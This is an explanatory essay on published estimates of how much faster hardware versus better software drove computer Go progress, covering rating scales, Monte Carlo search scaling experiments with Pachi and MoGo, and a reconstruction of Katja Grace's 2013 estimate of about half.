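# Published estimates of how much hardware and software each contributed to progress in computer Go

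## Go ratings, search programs and the idea of a hardware share

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The first program to play it dates from 1968. Grace (2020) concludes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs overtook human beginners some time before 1987 and the best humans in 2017. That year AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Computers also became enormously faster over these decades, which raises the question of how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and how much from better programs.

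Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judged the evidence consistent with hardware accounting for "around half" of all progress in Go. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explained 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs since 1990. These two figures measure different things. Grace estimated the share of progress due to hardware, while the 49% is an R-squared, the fraction of the variation in strength that a regression on computing power accounts for. Readers of the hardware tests that DeepMind published for AlphaGo have disagreed about how to split that program's gain between hardware and software.

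Either way, the number depends on a scale for playing strength, and Go has two that fit together badly.

### Stones and Elo points

The older scale is the system of ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and the number then rises to about 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have separate dan grades, from first to ninth, each perhaps a third the size of an amateur step. Players call one amateur step a stone because a handicap of one stone roughly makes up for it. For example, if a 1-dan player starts with two extra stones against a 3-dan player, each should win about half the games.

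Handicaps made it possible to rank programs that were far too weak to play good humans on level terms. At the end of 1997 three Taiwanese trainee professionals, roughly 6 dan in amateur terms, each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the leading program, and Handtalk won two of the three games. Wedd (2016), in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a chart built from public matches between humans and programs, reads this as a strength near 6 kyu. (Wedd counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½, and the European rating formula has the same correction.)

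The newer scale is the Elo rating, which comes from chess and turns a difference in points into a chance of winning. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of games, since 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* in the statistics magazine Chance. There is some dispute about which curve to use. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) gives an example in which A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The formula above gives A a 94.1% chance against C, while the bell curve that Arpad Elo originally proposed gives 95.4%.

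The number of Elo points a stone is worth depends on the strength of the players. Strong players are more consistent, so they turn a one-stone advantage into a win more reliably than weak players do. The rating formula that the European Go Database adopted in 1998 shows the size of this effect. It defines every amateur grade as 100 points and varies the chance of winning with rank, using a parameter that falls from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan. Although they look like Elo points, European points are therefore ranks written as numbers. Converting them to Elo points with the formula above gives the following.

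| Weaker player's rank | Chance of beating someone one grade stronger | Elo points in that grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 87 |
| 10 kyu | 33.9% | 116 |
| 1 dan | 26.9% | 174 |
| 5 dan | 22.3% | 217 |
| 7 dan | 19.3% | 248 |

Other sources give different figures from this table. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) put the chance of beating a player one grade stronger at around 20% for a 5 dan, or 241 Elo points, and close to 50% for a 30 kyu, or almost no Elo difference. Yet the new formula that the commission proposed gives a 5 dan a 28% chance against a 6 dan, or 161 points. The federation's database changed its algorithm in April 2021, according to *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. Other organisations' figures differ more. The estimates Labelle collected range from about 50 points per stone on one internet server to 302 among professionals.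 The American Go Association uses a constant of about 270 at every level, which Labelle thinks is clearly too high for weak players.

The share of progress credited to hardware depends heavily on how stones are converted to Elo points, even when the games and machines are the same. Suppose a program climbs fourteen stones, from 10 kyu to 5 dan, and faster machines explain 1,000 Elo points of the climb. At a flat 100 points per stone, the whole climb is 1,400 points and hardware accounts for 71% of it. Adding up the 1998 European formula grade by grade gives a climb of about 2,130 points and a hardware share of 47%. At the American rate, the climb is 3,780 points and the hardware share is 26%.

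### What the programs do with a faster computer

Go programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on knowledge of good play that programmers had hand-coded as patterns and rules. The programs spent their computation matching those patterns to the board and running short searches of local fights, and extra speed helped little once these were done. Chess programs of the time could use extra speed to search further ahead, but Go has too many possible moves for that and no simple way to evaluate the resulting positions. According to Wedd, growing processor power had little effect on how well Go programs played from about 2000 to 2006. If that is right, measuring the value of hardware on later programs and applying it to these years overstates hardware's contribution.

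Monte Carlo tree search, which reached Go in 2006, gave programs a way to use the extra speed. To judge a position, the program runs a playout, a simulated game in which it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends, and records who won. It keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, with a count of tries and wins for each. In every round it walks down the tree by picking the move with the highest score at each step, runs a playout from the position it reaches, and updates the counts for the moves it picked. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) describes a basic version in which a move's score is w/n + √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, and N is the number of visits to the position. The first term favours moves that have done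 well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. If N is 1,000, a move with 330 wins in 600 tries scores 0.70 and a move with 10 wins in 20 tries scores 1.33, so the program tries the second one next, even though its record is worse. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. There is always another playout to run, so a machine twice as fast can run twice as many in the same time, and the work also splits easily across many processors.

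From 2015 the strongest programs added neural networks to the tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used policy networks to select moves and value networks to evaluate positions. Most of the computation during a game now goes into running the networks on the positions that the search reaches. AlphaGo's policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple rule it used inside playouts took 2 microseconds. The networks also have to be trained before the program plays. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely from games against itself, trained for three days before it beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, and it was stronger still after 40 days (Google DeepMind, 2017). Playing compute is the computation that a program uses to choose its moves during a game, and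 training compute is the computation used beforehand to train its networks. For the older kinds of program, only playing compute matters much.

Developers mostly test their programs against other programs, since humans are slow and soon get tired, but the resulting ratings can mislead. Bourki and colleagues, who worked on the Monte Carlo program MoGo, describe it as widely known that extra computation brings much less improvement against humans, or against programs of a different type, than against a copy of the same program. Part of the reason is that a copy has the same weaknesses, so it is less likely than a human to steer the game toward positions that expose them. MoGo was bad at the semeai, a race between two groups of stones to capture each other. In one test position the race was already won, and even a beginner could see that the right move was elsewhere on the board. MoGo found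 a good move every time with 1,000 playouts per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000.

AlphaGo's early rating is also hard to measure because the program was so much stronger than its opponents. On a single machine, it won all but one of 500 games against the other leading programs, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. If the games are treated as one match, that score implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, but one more loss would have reduced the lead to about 960. Google's team also had AlphaGo give those programs four free moves. This brings the scores closer to even, but converting them to a rating again requires knowing how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth.

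### Hardware share and software share

The hardware share is the fraction of a total gain in strength that an estimate credits to more computation, and the software share is the fraction credited to better programs. In the example climb from 10 kyu to 5 dan, the hardware share under the European formula was 1,000/2,130, or 47%, which leaves 53% for software. That subtraction assumes that the two contributions are additive. There is some reason to doubt this, because faster chips were not useful in Go until there was a new algorithm.

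MIRI, announcing *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, defined algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. MoGo's early improvement came close to a pure software gain of this kind. In *MoGo*, Gelly, Wang and colleagues held the program to 70,000 playouts per move and matched it against GNU Go, a knowledge-based program. MoGo won 46.9% of its games with uniformly random playouts and 81% with the improved playouts of November 2006, a gain of roughly 270 Elo points against this one opponent. But a fixed number of playouts isn't quite a fixed amount of hardware, because a playout that checks for patterns at every move takes longer than a random one.

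"Hardware" is the vaguer of the two words. The playing compute behind a move is a product of how much computation a dollar buys, how many dollars' worth of machine the program runs on, and how long it may think. Someone who says that hardware improved Go programs may mean any of these:

- Chips got cheaper for the same performance, which is what people usually have in mind when they cite Moore's law.
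- Developers spent more money and ran their programs on more chips.
- The program got more time per move. Going from 15 seconds to a minute is two doublings of computation, with no new equipment.

Programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, Wedd notes, and in October 2015 AlphaGo played a match on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Chips improved far less than that in eleven months. Thompson and colleagues make a similar comparison over a longer period, between AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. By their rough count, chips became 100 times better in the twenty years between the two, and AlphaGo used 75 times as many processors, which gave it about 7,500 times the computing power. That is 6.6 doublings from better chips and 6.2 from buying more of them. Only the doublings from better chips are clearly relevant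 to what would have happened to computer Go without Moore's law.

Unfortunately, researchers can seldom separate the three using the records. Much of the data on programs between 2005 and 2013 comes from the KGS Go Server, a website where programs played humans and earned ranks. Programs there could run on any hardware, and Grace points out that they tended to run on more impressive hardware for more important competitions. A program that gained a rank on KGS might have had a better algorithm, a bigger machine, or both.

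Researchers use four main methods to estimate a share from such records. The residual method estimates hardware's contribution, subtracts it from the total gain, and attributes the rest to software. An ablation removes or reduces one part of a system, such as a network or half of the processors, and measures how much performance falls. A regression fits a line to many programs' strength and computing power, giving a slope (such as points per tenfold increase in computing power) and an R-squared. An old-and-new comparison runs old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, which measures each contribution directly but requires an old program that still runs.

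## How much Pachi, MoGo and FatMan gained from each doubling of computation

The residual method needs to know how many Elo points a fixed program gains from twice the computation, which is its return per doubling. If a program gains G points on a machine k times as fast, the return is G / log₂ k. For example, a gain of 260 points from a sixfold speedup is 260/2.58, or about 100 points per doubling. A program with that return would win 64% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computation. (Grace puts the win rate at roughly 65%, which is 108 points.)

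Grace's survey relied on two experiments, one with the program Pachi and the other with MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. In both, each doubling of computation added about 100 points, but only over part of the range tested.

### Pachi against Fuego

Pachi is an open-source Monte Carlo program developed by Baudiš and Gailly. Their 2012 paper, *PACHI*, tested it on the full 19×19 board against Fuego 1.1, an open-source program from the University of Alberta. Fuego always had 550,000 playouts per move, while Pachi had from 15,625 to 8 million, a range of nine doublings. The programs played about 5,000 games at each setting.

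At 250,000 playouts, Pachi took about 4 seconds per move, the same as Fuego, but was already about three stones stronger. Baudiš and Gailly therefore gave Fuego a head start of 50.5 points on the board to keep the games close. They repeated the experiment with 22.5 points and got a curve of nearly the same shape, so the gain from each doubling doesn't seem to depend much on how even the match is.

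Pachi gained about 100 Elo points per doubling in the middle of the range, around the setting where the two programs took equal time. At the top of the range it gained about 50, with no sign of a plateau. Baudiš and Gailly could not test higher settings because a game at 8 million playouts per move already took more than nine hours. If the gain per doubling fell evenly from 100 to 50 between 250,000 playouts and 8 million, those five doublings added about 375 points in total, compared with 500 at a constant 100 per doubling.

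Below 250,000 playouts, Baudiš and Gailly ran Pachi on fewer than 16 processor threads so that each move took at least about two seconds, and a doubling mostly meant more hardware. From 250,000 playouts up, Pachi always had 16 threads, and a doubling meant twice the thinking time.

### MoGo and FatMan on a small board

In 2008 the programmer Don Dailey ran a larger study in which MoGo and FatMan played at many levels, each with twice the playouts of the one below. At the lowest level, MoGo used 64 playouts per move and FatMan used 1,024, because FatMan needed that many to be about as strong. MoGo's better software was therefore worth four doublings of playouts at that level, although a FatMan playout may have taken less computation.

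Dailey's study used a 9×9 board, which Grace's description does not mention. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, calls it an old 9×9 study in a reply to Laskos in the forum thread *Go questions*. The opponents were the other levels of both programs, plus GNU Go, whose rating Dailey fixed at 1800.

McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, forwarded a message in which Dailey listed MoGo's ratings at the first ten levels above the starting one, along with the ratings it got from games against GNU Go alone. A forum user, topazg, in *Computer are strong?!*, copied out later ratings for the higher levels. Together they give these average returns per doubling:

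| MoGo's playouts per move | Elo per doubling, all opponents | Elo per doubling, GNU Go only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 to 2,048 | 266 | 203 |
| 2,048 to 65,536 | 144 | 101 |
| 65,536 to 4.2 million | 82 | – |

Against the full mixture of opponents, the gain per doubling falls to 100 Elo somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of playouts per move. Applying "about 100 per doubling" to a program that runs a few hundred playouts per move understates the contribution of hardware by more than half.

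Applying the result to 19×19 requires assuming that the curve has the same shape on the bigger board, perhaps shifted to allow for slower playouts. In the thread with topazg's figures, another user, liquido, saw no reason why the trend should not hold there, but had not seen or run any tests. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on both boards against a copy of itself with half the playouts. The win rates convert to Elo points as follows.

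| Playouts for the weaker side | 9×9 win rate | 9×9 Elo | 19×19 win rate | 19×19 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain from a doubling on 9×9 is a poor guide to the gain on 19×19. At 16,000 playouts, a doubling was worth twice as much on 19×19 as on 9×9, but at 256,000 it was worth less on 19×19. Coulom's rule of thumb for games between programs is 70 points per doubling on 9×9 and 100 on 19×19. Dailey's study is good evidence that returns diminish, but its numbers should not be used in calculations about 19×19 Go, for which the Pachi curve is a much better source.

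### Why returns diminish

Part of the explanation is that the random error in a move's estimated win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. After 1,000 playouts of a move, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and another thousand reduces it to 1.1. After a million it is 0.05 points, so another million will rarely change which move looks best.

More playouts also don't correct mistakes that all the playouts share, such as MoGo's errors in capturing races. Bourki and colleagues regard such bias as the main limitation of Monte Carlo search. They tried to fix it by adding a specialised solver for the races, but none of the versions they tested won more than half its games against the original.

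Richard Segal, who worked on running Fuego on large IBM machines, described a third difficulty on a Go programmers' mailing list in 2011. If a move looks good for a million playouts and the search then finds the reply that refutes it, the program may have to visit that reply millions more times before the move's average drops enough for another move to overtake it.

Segal thought Fuego's strength had a ceiling. In self-play on 19×19, with 1,000 games per doubling of thinking time, the gain shrank with each doubling. He fitted an exponential curve to the gains, and by his reading it levelled off below expert play and within 500 Elo points of Fuego's strength on a 32-core machine. Don Dailey objected that the fitted ceiling was 4,154 points above Fuego at one minute per game. At 100 points per rank, that would be 41 ranks, far beyond any human. But a rank is worth more like 200 points among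 strong amateurs, and these were self-play points, so the true distance is probably much smaller. Nick Wedd pointed out that shrinking gains don't imply a ceiling, since log(log N) grows ever more slowly but without limit. Segal had acknowledged that curve fitting might not distinguish a ceiling from a very slow rise.

The slope at the settings where programs competed matters more for estimating hardware's share of progress than the ceiling does. But the dispute about the ceiling is a good reason not to extend any of these curves past their last measured point.

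### Self-play and other opponents

When Baudiš and Gailly moved Pachi from one core to two, it gained 380 Elo points against the single-core version but only 150 against Fuego. They call the usual practice of reporting self-play results "rather misleading". The stronger copy searches mostly the same moves as the weaker one and evaluates them the same way, so its search tends to cover the line the weaker copy is following and go a little further. Much of this advantage disappears against a program that evaluates positions differently.

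Dailey found a smaller gap. The table of MoGo's returns shows a gain of 144 points per doubling against all opponents and 101 against GNU Go alone. He had expected some discrepancy, but its size surprised him. The comparison had two flaws. Dailey had set GNU Go to a different level than in the main study, and a follow-up suggested that this level was slightly weaker. MoGo also won 95% of its games at the top level, so a few more losses would have changed its rating noticeably. In Coulom's experience with Crazy Stone, a gain of N points against another Monte Carlo program is usually worth about N/2 against GNU Go.

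Playing humans differs from self-play even more than playing other programs does, and there is little evidence of how much each doubling helped against them. Coulom sometimes measured a 100-point improvement against programs and then saw almost no change when the new version played people on the KGS server. He also guessed that Crazy Stone would still lose to professionals if it ran a million times faster. That speedup is about 20 doublings, and he put the professionals' lead at more than 1,000 points, so he can't have expected much more than 50 points per doubling on average against them.

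Pachi's ranks on KGS fit that guess. According to Baudiš and Gailly, it held 1 dan with 8 threads on one desktop processor and 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. That is a gain of two ranks from 176 times as many threads, or 7.5 doublings. Two ranks are worth about 360 Elo points under the European formula, so the gain was a little under 50 points per doubling. This figure could easily be off by half, because the ranks are rounded to whole grades, KGS ranks are not quite the same as European ones, and a cluster wastes some of its computation. A contributor to the thread with topazg's figures gave another example. The Many Faces of Go was supposed to be 1 dan on an ordinary two-core computer, and it was 2 dan on KGS with a machine about six times as powerful. At 174 points for the rank, that is 67 per doubling.

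If each doubling of computation gains a program closer to 50 points than 100 against humans, estimates based on games between programs overstate hardware's share of progress up the human ranks by about a factor of two. In the earlier example of a climb from 10 kyu to 5 dan, hardware contributed 1,000 points, or 47%. If those points came from ten doublings at 100 points each, hardware's share would fall to 23% at 50 points each.

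### Losses from parallel search

Much of the extra hardware behind the strongest programs consisted of more processors. Monte Carlo search loses very little efficiency when it is split among processors in one machine, because they can all work on one tree in shared memory. Baudiš and Gailly found that Pachi was as strong on 22 cores as on a single core with 21.7 times as much computing time, and Coulom saw almost linear scaling up to 24 cores.

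Each machine in a cluster has to build its own tree and can get the others' results only through messages. Pachi's machines shared statistics only about the immediate candidate moves, over an ordinary office network, so they often repeated one another's work. Going from 2 machines to 64 added 160 Elo points against Fuego, or 32 per doubling. Baudiš and Gailly raised this to 200 points, or 40 per doubling, by giving each machine some fictitious wins on different moves, which pushed the machines to search different parts of the tree. Self-play also overstated the cluster's gains. The 128-machine version was 340 points stronger than the 2-machine version when they played each other, but only 200 points stronger when both played Fuego.

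A faster network helps a lot. Olivier Teytaud told Wegner (2008, *Parallel algorithms*) that MoGo's developers had disappointing results over ordinary Ethernet. They then moved to specialised networks, where machines could share the busiest parts of their trees about 20 times a second. Bourki and colleagues later found that 32 machines beat one in 95.1% of games on 19×19. That is a gain of about 515 Elo points, or 103 per doubling, though it was measured in self-play. On 9×9 the score was 75.9%, or 40 points per doubling, and going from 16 machines to 32 added almost nothing.

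Results against GNU Go are again lower. In *Intell 48-core CPU scales to 1k cores*, Corbit calculated a gain of 54 points per doubling for a published cluster algorithm that won 40.5% of its games against GNU Go with one worker machine and 70.5% with sixteen.

A cluster's processor count is therefore a poor measure of its useful computation. Two programs running on the same number of processors can differ by several doublings in effective search, depending on whether the processors share memory and how fast the network is.

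### Playouts as a stand-in for hardware

Grace calls the number of playouts "a very good proxy for computational intensity". This holds for a single program on one machine and board size, where twice the playouts take about twice the time. The proxy is much less reliable across programs. Pachi ran 250,000 playouts in the time Fuego took for 550,000, and even those counts measure different things, because Fuego's includes playouts kept from the search for earlier moves and Pachi's does not. Playouts are also faster on smaller boards. In liquido's timings, they ran 4.7 times as fast on 9×9 as on 19×19, which is roughly the ratio of points on the two boards.

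Programmers also change how much computation each playout takes. Coulom mentions that Crazy Stone's playouts had become half as fast as in an earlier version. The newer program was presumably stronger anyway, because each playout was better. An estimate that measures computation by counting playouts would record this as a loss of one doubling, although the hardware had not changed.

The returns measured on Monte Carlo programs also seem too low for the neural-network programs that replaced them. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played a neural version of Crazy Stone against itself with 5 and 10 seconds per move. Doubling the time was worth 168 points on a phone and 147 on a PC. Each figure rests on 80 games, so the phone result could be anything from about 90 to 270. Laskos also judged the program to be about 3 dan on the phone and 6 dan on the PC, which was 10 to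 12 times as fast. Under the European formula, that difference in human rank is about 180 points per doubling. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook's reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaZero, reported about 200 points for each doubling of search during play, even with the fully trained network. Applying a return of 100 points per doubling, taken from Pachi, would credit hardware with only about half of what these later programs gained.

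## Katja Grace's 2013 survey and its estimate of about half

Katja Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* as a visiting researcher at MIRI. MIRI wanted the data for its work on the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. The past pace of software improvement might help estimate how quickly that would happen. Besides chess and Go, Grace looked at logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation software and machine learning. Go takes up about seven of the fifty pages, and Grace calls the survey "a collection of first glances".

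Grace used the residual method for Go, taking the return of about 100 Elo points per doubling from the Pachi and MoGo experiments. Grace based hardware growth on the general rate at which computers get faster, assuming that programmers usually had up-to-date machines. Most of the Go section is therefore about how quickly the programs improved.

### The evidence for a stone a year

The oldest match results in the survey come from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. Each year's winning program could play three trainee professionals with a set handicap, and it won an extra prize if it took two of the three games. Grace puts progress in these matches at a bit under a stone per year, but describes it as jumpy. The record fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another three years it did not change.

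Much of the jumpiness came from the prize rules. According to Wedd's match records at computer-go.info, the prizes were two stones apart, and programs could compete for the next one only after some program had won the one before. Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991. Handtalk won at 15 and at 13 on the same day in November 1995, and at 11 in 1997. The programs that tried in 1998, 1999 and 2000 lost all nine games at 9 stones. The winning handicap therefore fell by six stones in the six years from 1991 to 1997, or in nine years if the failures count as no progress.

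The opponents varied too. They were young 5 dans in 1991, 12-year-old 3 dans in 1993 and strong 6 dans in 1999. A 6 dan who gives 15 stones is a much harder opponent than a 3 dan who gives 15, and the three-stone difference is half the programs' total gain between 1991 and 1997.

People who had studied a program's weaknesses could beat it at far larger handicaps, so a handicap record from a few games against newcomers shows only how strong the program was against newcomers. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, later one of Pachi's authors and then only a 5 kyu, beat Handtalk while giving it 17 stones. By Wedd's way of counting handicaps, that result puts Handtalk at 21 or 22 kyu, whereas its games against the trainees in 1997 put it near 6 kyu. (Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker.) The same year Martin Müller, a 5 dan, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won, three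 months before that program played the trainees for the Ing prize.

For the 1980s, Grace had only educated guesses from Sensei's Library, a collaborative Go website, and from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the early figures are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Milestones in the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* allow a rough check. A program described by its developers in 1978 beat a 22 kyu player, and Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012. If the 1978 program was itself about 22 kyu, programs gained 27 ranks in 34 years, or 0.8 a year. One win is slim evidence of a rank, but this rate is in line with Grace's figure.

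The evidence is better for the years after programs began to play regularly on KGS. Grace collected the ratings of programs that entered KGS tournaments from 2005 to 2013. She also followed Zen19, a version of Zen, which gained close to one dan a year from 2009. A list at Sensei's Library, which records when programs first held a rank for at least 20 rated games in a row, also shows gains of about a stone a year. But these sources all use KGS ratings, so their agreement mainly confirms that Grace read the ratings correctly. Grace's chart for 2009 to 2013 also leaves out any program that never reached a dan rank, which makes the typical program's progress look faster than it was.

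Hardware was not held fixed in any of these results, and Grace found no readily available data on the machines or time limits in the Ing matches. The estimate of a stone a year seems reasonably good for the combined effect of hardware and software, at least from about 1991, but dividing it between the two requires outside assumptions about the hardware.

### What Grace concluded

Grace reports that Go programs improved by about one stone per year for three decades, and that the gains from hardware doublings are "consistent with accounting for around half of all progress". This is weaker than a measurement of 50%, since the same data could also be consistent with other shares. In the conclusion, Grace writes that the chess and Go results point to hardware and software "contributing roughly equally".

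The survey's abstract gives a ratio of software gains to hardware gains for the survey's areas in general, with gains from algorithms "fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware progress". If software contributed r times as much as hardware, its share of the total is r/(1 + r), so ratios of 50% and 100% correspond to software shares of one third and one half. The estimate of "around half" for Go is at the top of that range. A reader who mistakes the ratio for a share would conclude that software contributed at least half of the progress, when the abstract implies that it contributed at most half.

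*Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, repeats the range "with low confidence" rather than giving a second estimate. It adds that the group had not recently examined the topic carefully.

Go programmers had guessed at an even split before the survey. In a message to their mailing list, Ian (2009) quotes an earlier contributor who wrote that software and hardware had contributed about equally to chess programs and saw no reason to expect Go to be different.

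### A reconstruction of the arithmetic

Grace's Go section does not print a calculation of the hardware share, and it gives neither a doubling time for hardware nor an Elo value for a stone. The following is a reconstruction from the survey's other figures:

hardware share = (doublings per year × Elo per doubling) / (stones per year × Elo per stone).

If hardware doubles every two years and each doubling adds 100 points, the 15 doublings in thirty years add 1,500 points. If programs gained thirty stones in that time and each stone is worth 100 points, the total gain is 3,000 points and the hardware share is half. The table shows the share under other assumptions, all with a gain of one stone per year.

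| Hardware doubles every | Elo per doubling | Share if a stone is 100 Elo | 130 Elo | 200 Elo | 270 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 100 | 67% | 51% | 33% | 25% |
| 1.5 years | 60 | 40% | 31% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 years | 100 | 50% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| 2 years | 60 | 30% | 23% | 15% | 11% |

Even with reasonable inputs, the share ranges from 11% to 67%, because moderate errors in three inputs multiply into a large one. The value of a stone affects the share most, and the survey gives no guidance on it.

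For improvement over three decades, 130 Elo points per grade is probably the best single value. It is the average from 20 kyu to 5 dan under the 1998 European formula. The higher values suit strong players better. In a reply to Laskos, Coulom equated a five-stone handicap against professionals with more than 1,000 Elo points, or over 200 per stone. Laskos had heard that a 2 dan beats a 1 dan about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points. The last column uses the American Go Association's constant.

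A return of 100 points per doubling comes from games between programs. Pachi and The Many Faces of Go appear to have gained closer to 60 against humans. Progress in stones is mostly progress against humans, so the lower figure fits the calculation better. At 130 points per stone, it gives a hardware share of 23% to 31%. An estimate of around half requires the 100-point return and a fairly low number of points per stone.

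Working directly in stones avoids the Elo conversion. If programs gain a stone a year and hardware doubles every two years, hardware accounts for half the progress only if each doubling is worth a full stone. On KGS, Pachi gained about 0.27 stones per doubling and The Many Faces of Go about 0.39. At those rates, hardware's share would be 13% to 26%. But both programs were already at dan level, where each stone is harder to gain, so a thirty-year average would be somewhat higher. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go (2011)* also argued that pure tree search would not reach professional level on large boards in the foreseeable future, because each gain in strength needed too much extra computing power.

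Zen provides another check, because it was a Monte Carlo program and some of its hardware is on record. According to computer-go.info, Zen ran on eight cores at 2.26 GHz for a match in August 2009. By November 2012 it ran on a cluster of four PCs with 30 cores at 4 GHz, and the same setup ran the KGS accounts Zen19D and Zen19S. Cores multiplied by clock speed rose 6.6 times, or 2.7 doublings, in a little over three years. At one dan a year and about 200 points per dan, Zen gained around 650 points over the same period. Hardware would account for 42% of this gain if each doubling added 100 points, and 21% if each added 50.

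The true figure for Zen could well be lower, because its cluster must have wasted some computation. On the other hand, the calculation ignores that newer cores do more work per clock cycle. So even in the period when the returns from Pachi and MoGo fit best, an even split is at the high end of the plausible range.

### Returns from before tree search

The largest unstated assumption is that a doubling of computing power helped the programs of the 1980s and 1990s as much as it helped Pachi, MoGo and FatMan. The Pachi and MoGo experiments date from 2008 to 2011. Monte Carlo tree search was first used in Go in 2006, so for more than two of the three decades in Grace's summary, the leading programs used other methods.

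According to *Learning to Play (2026)*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, most early programs used hand-written rules to generate a few likely moves, searched among those, and evaluated the resulting positions by estimating territory. A faster computer let them search the chosen moves more deeply, but it could not recover a good move that the rules had discarded or correct a bad estimate of territory.

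The British Go Association says that by 2006 the doubling of processor speeds "did not help", because the best programs' algorithms scaled badly, if at all. That agrees with Wedd's view of the years from 2000, so faster processors may have added almost nothing to playing strength in that period.

The nine lost games at the end of the Ing challenge loosely fit this. A stone is worth about 134 Elo points near 6 kyu. If Handtalk was level with the trainees at 11 stones in 1997, and later programs gained 100 points from each doubling of machine speed and nothing from better software, they would have lost all nine games at 9 stones only 3% to 5% of the time. But Handtalk had lost all three of its games at 11 stones in 1996. If it was one stone weaker than its 1997 result implies, the chance of nine losses rises to around 20%.

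A counterexample from 2004 is SlugGo, which David Doshay's team built on top of the knowledge program GNU Go and which used GNU Go's own moves to look further ahead. A correspondent credited it with a gain of two stones for 18 times the computing time. Doshay (2004), in *SlugGo v.s. Many Faces*, replied that 18 was the increase in waiting time. The work ran on eight processors in parallel, so total computation had grown by a factor of up to 18 × 8 = 144, or 7.2 doublings. Doshay thought the gain was more than two stones, and in another message he put the value of looking 16 moves ahead at about three stones.

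Two or three stones from 7.2 doublings is 0.28 to 0.42 stones per doubling, about as much as Pachi and The Many Faces of Go gained on KGS. The SlugGo figures are less reliable because they are impressions from a small number of games against other programs. They also don't show that a faster machine alone would have improved GNU Go, since someone had to write the lookahead first. Still, a knowledge program with the right additions could evidently make use of more computation.

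One can redo the estimate with different returns to hardware before and after 2006. This calculation assumes that programs gained a stone a year from 1983 to 2013, and that hardware provided half of the gain from 2006 onwards. If hardware provided nothing in the first 23 years, it accounts for 3.5 of the 30 stones, or 12%. If the earlier programs gained as much per doubling as SlugGo did, the share is between 22% and 33%. The share reaches half only if hardware was as valuable before tree search as after it.

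However, the statements that extra processor power was useless concern the years around 2000 to 2006, and the 1980s may have been different. The first computer Go tournament that the British Go Association knows of, in 1984, used BBC Micro home computers and a 13×13 board. In 1981 the magazine Byte had described a Go program that fitted in one kilobyte of memory. A machine with so little memory has no room for a large library of patterns, so early hardware improvements probably helped by letting programmers put more knowledge into their programs. None of the experiments with playouts measures this benefit.

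Grace suggested testing this by running historical programs on modern hardware. If a 1990 program played no better on a 2013 computer, that would be good evidence that hardware accounted for only a small share of progress in that era. The reverse test, running a Monte Carlo program on a 1990 computer, might make hardware look far more important.

### What the residual credits to software

Under the residual method, any error in hardware's share causes an equal and opposite error in software's. In an example from Grace's chess section, David Levy and Monty Newborn had estimated that searching one move deeper took a sixfold increase in speed and added about 200 Elo points. As evidence, they noted that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs had gained 200 points for each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed. But if hardware alone explained those gains, software had made almost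 no progress in eleven years, which Grace considered implausible.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe the survey's method for chess and Go much as it is reconstructed above, with Moore's law as the measure of hardware progress. They caution that most of the survey's estimates "require substantial amounts of judgment", but still take it as evidence that hardware and software progress can be of similar size. For Go, that conclusion seems fair if "similar" allows for a factor of about three.

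An estimate that subtracts only Moore's law from total progress also counts any gains from using bigger machines as software progress. In August 2008, MoGo was running on a 3,200-core supercomputer when it beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Its core count was 10.6 doublings above that of a two-core desktop from the same year, an increase that would take about two decades at the pace of Moore's law.

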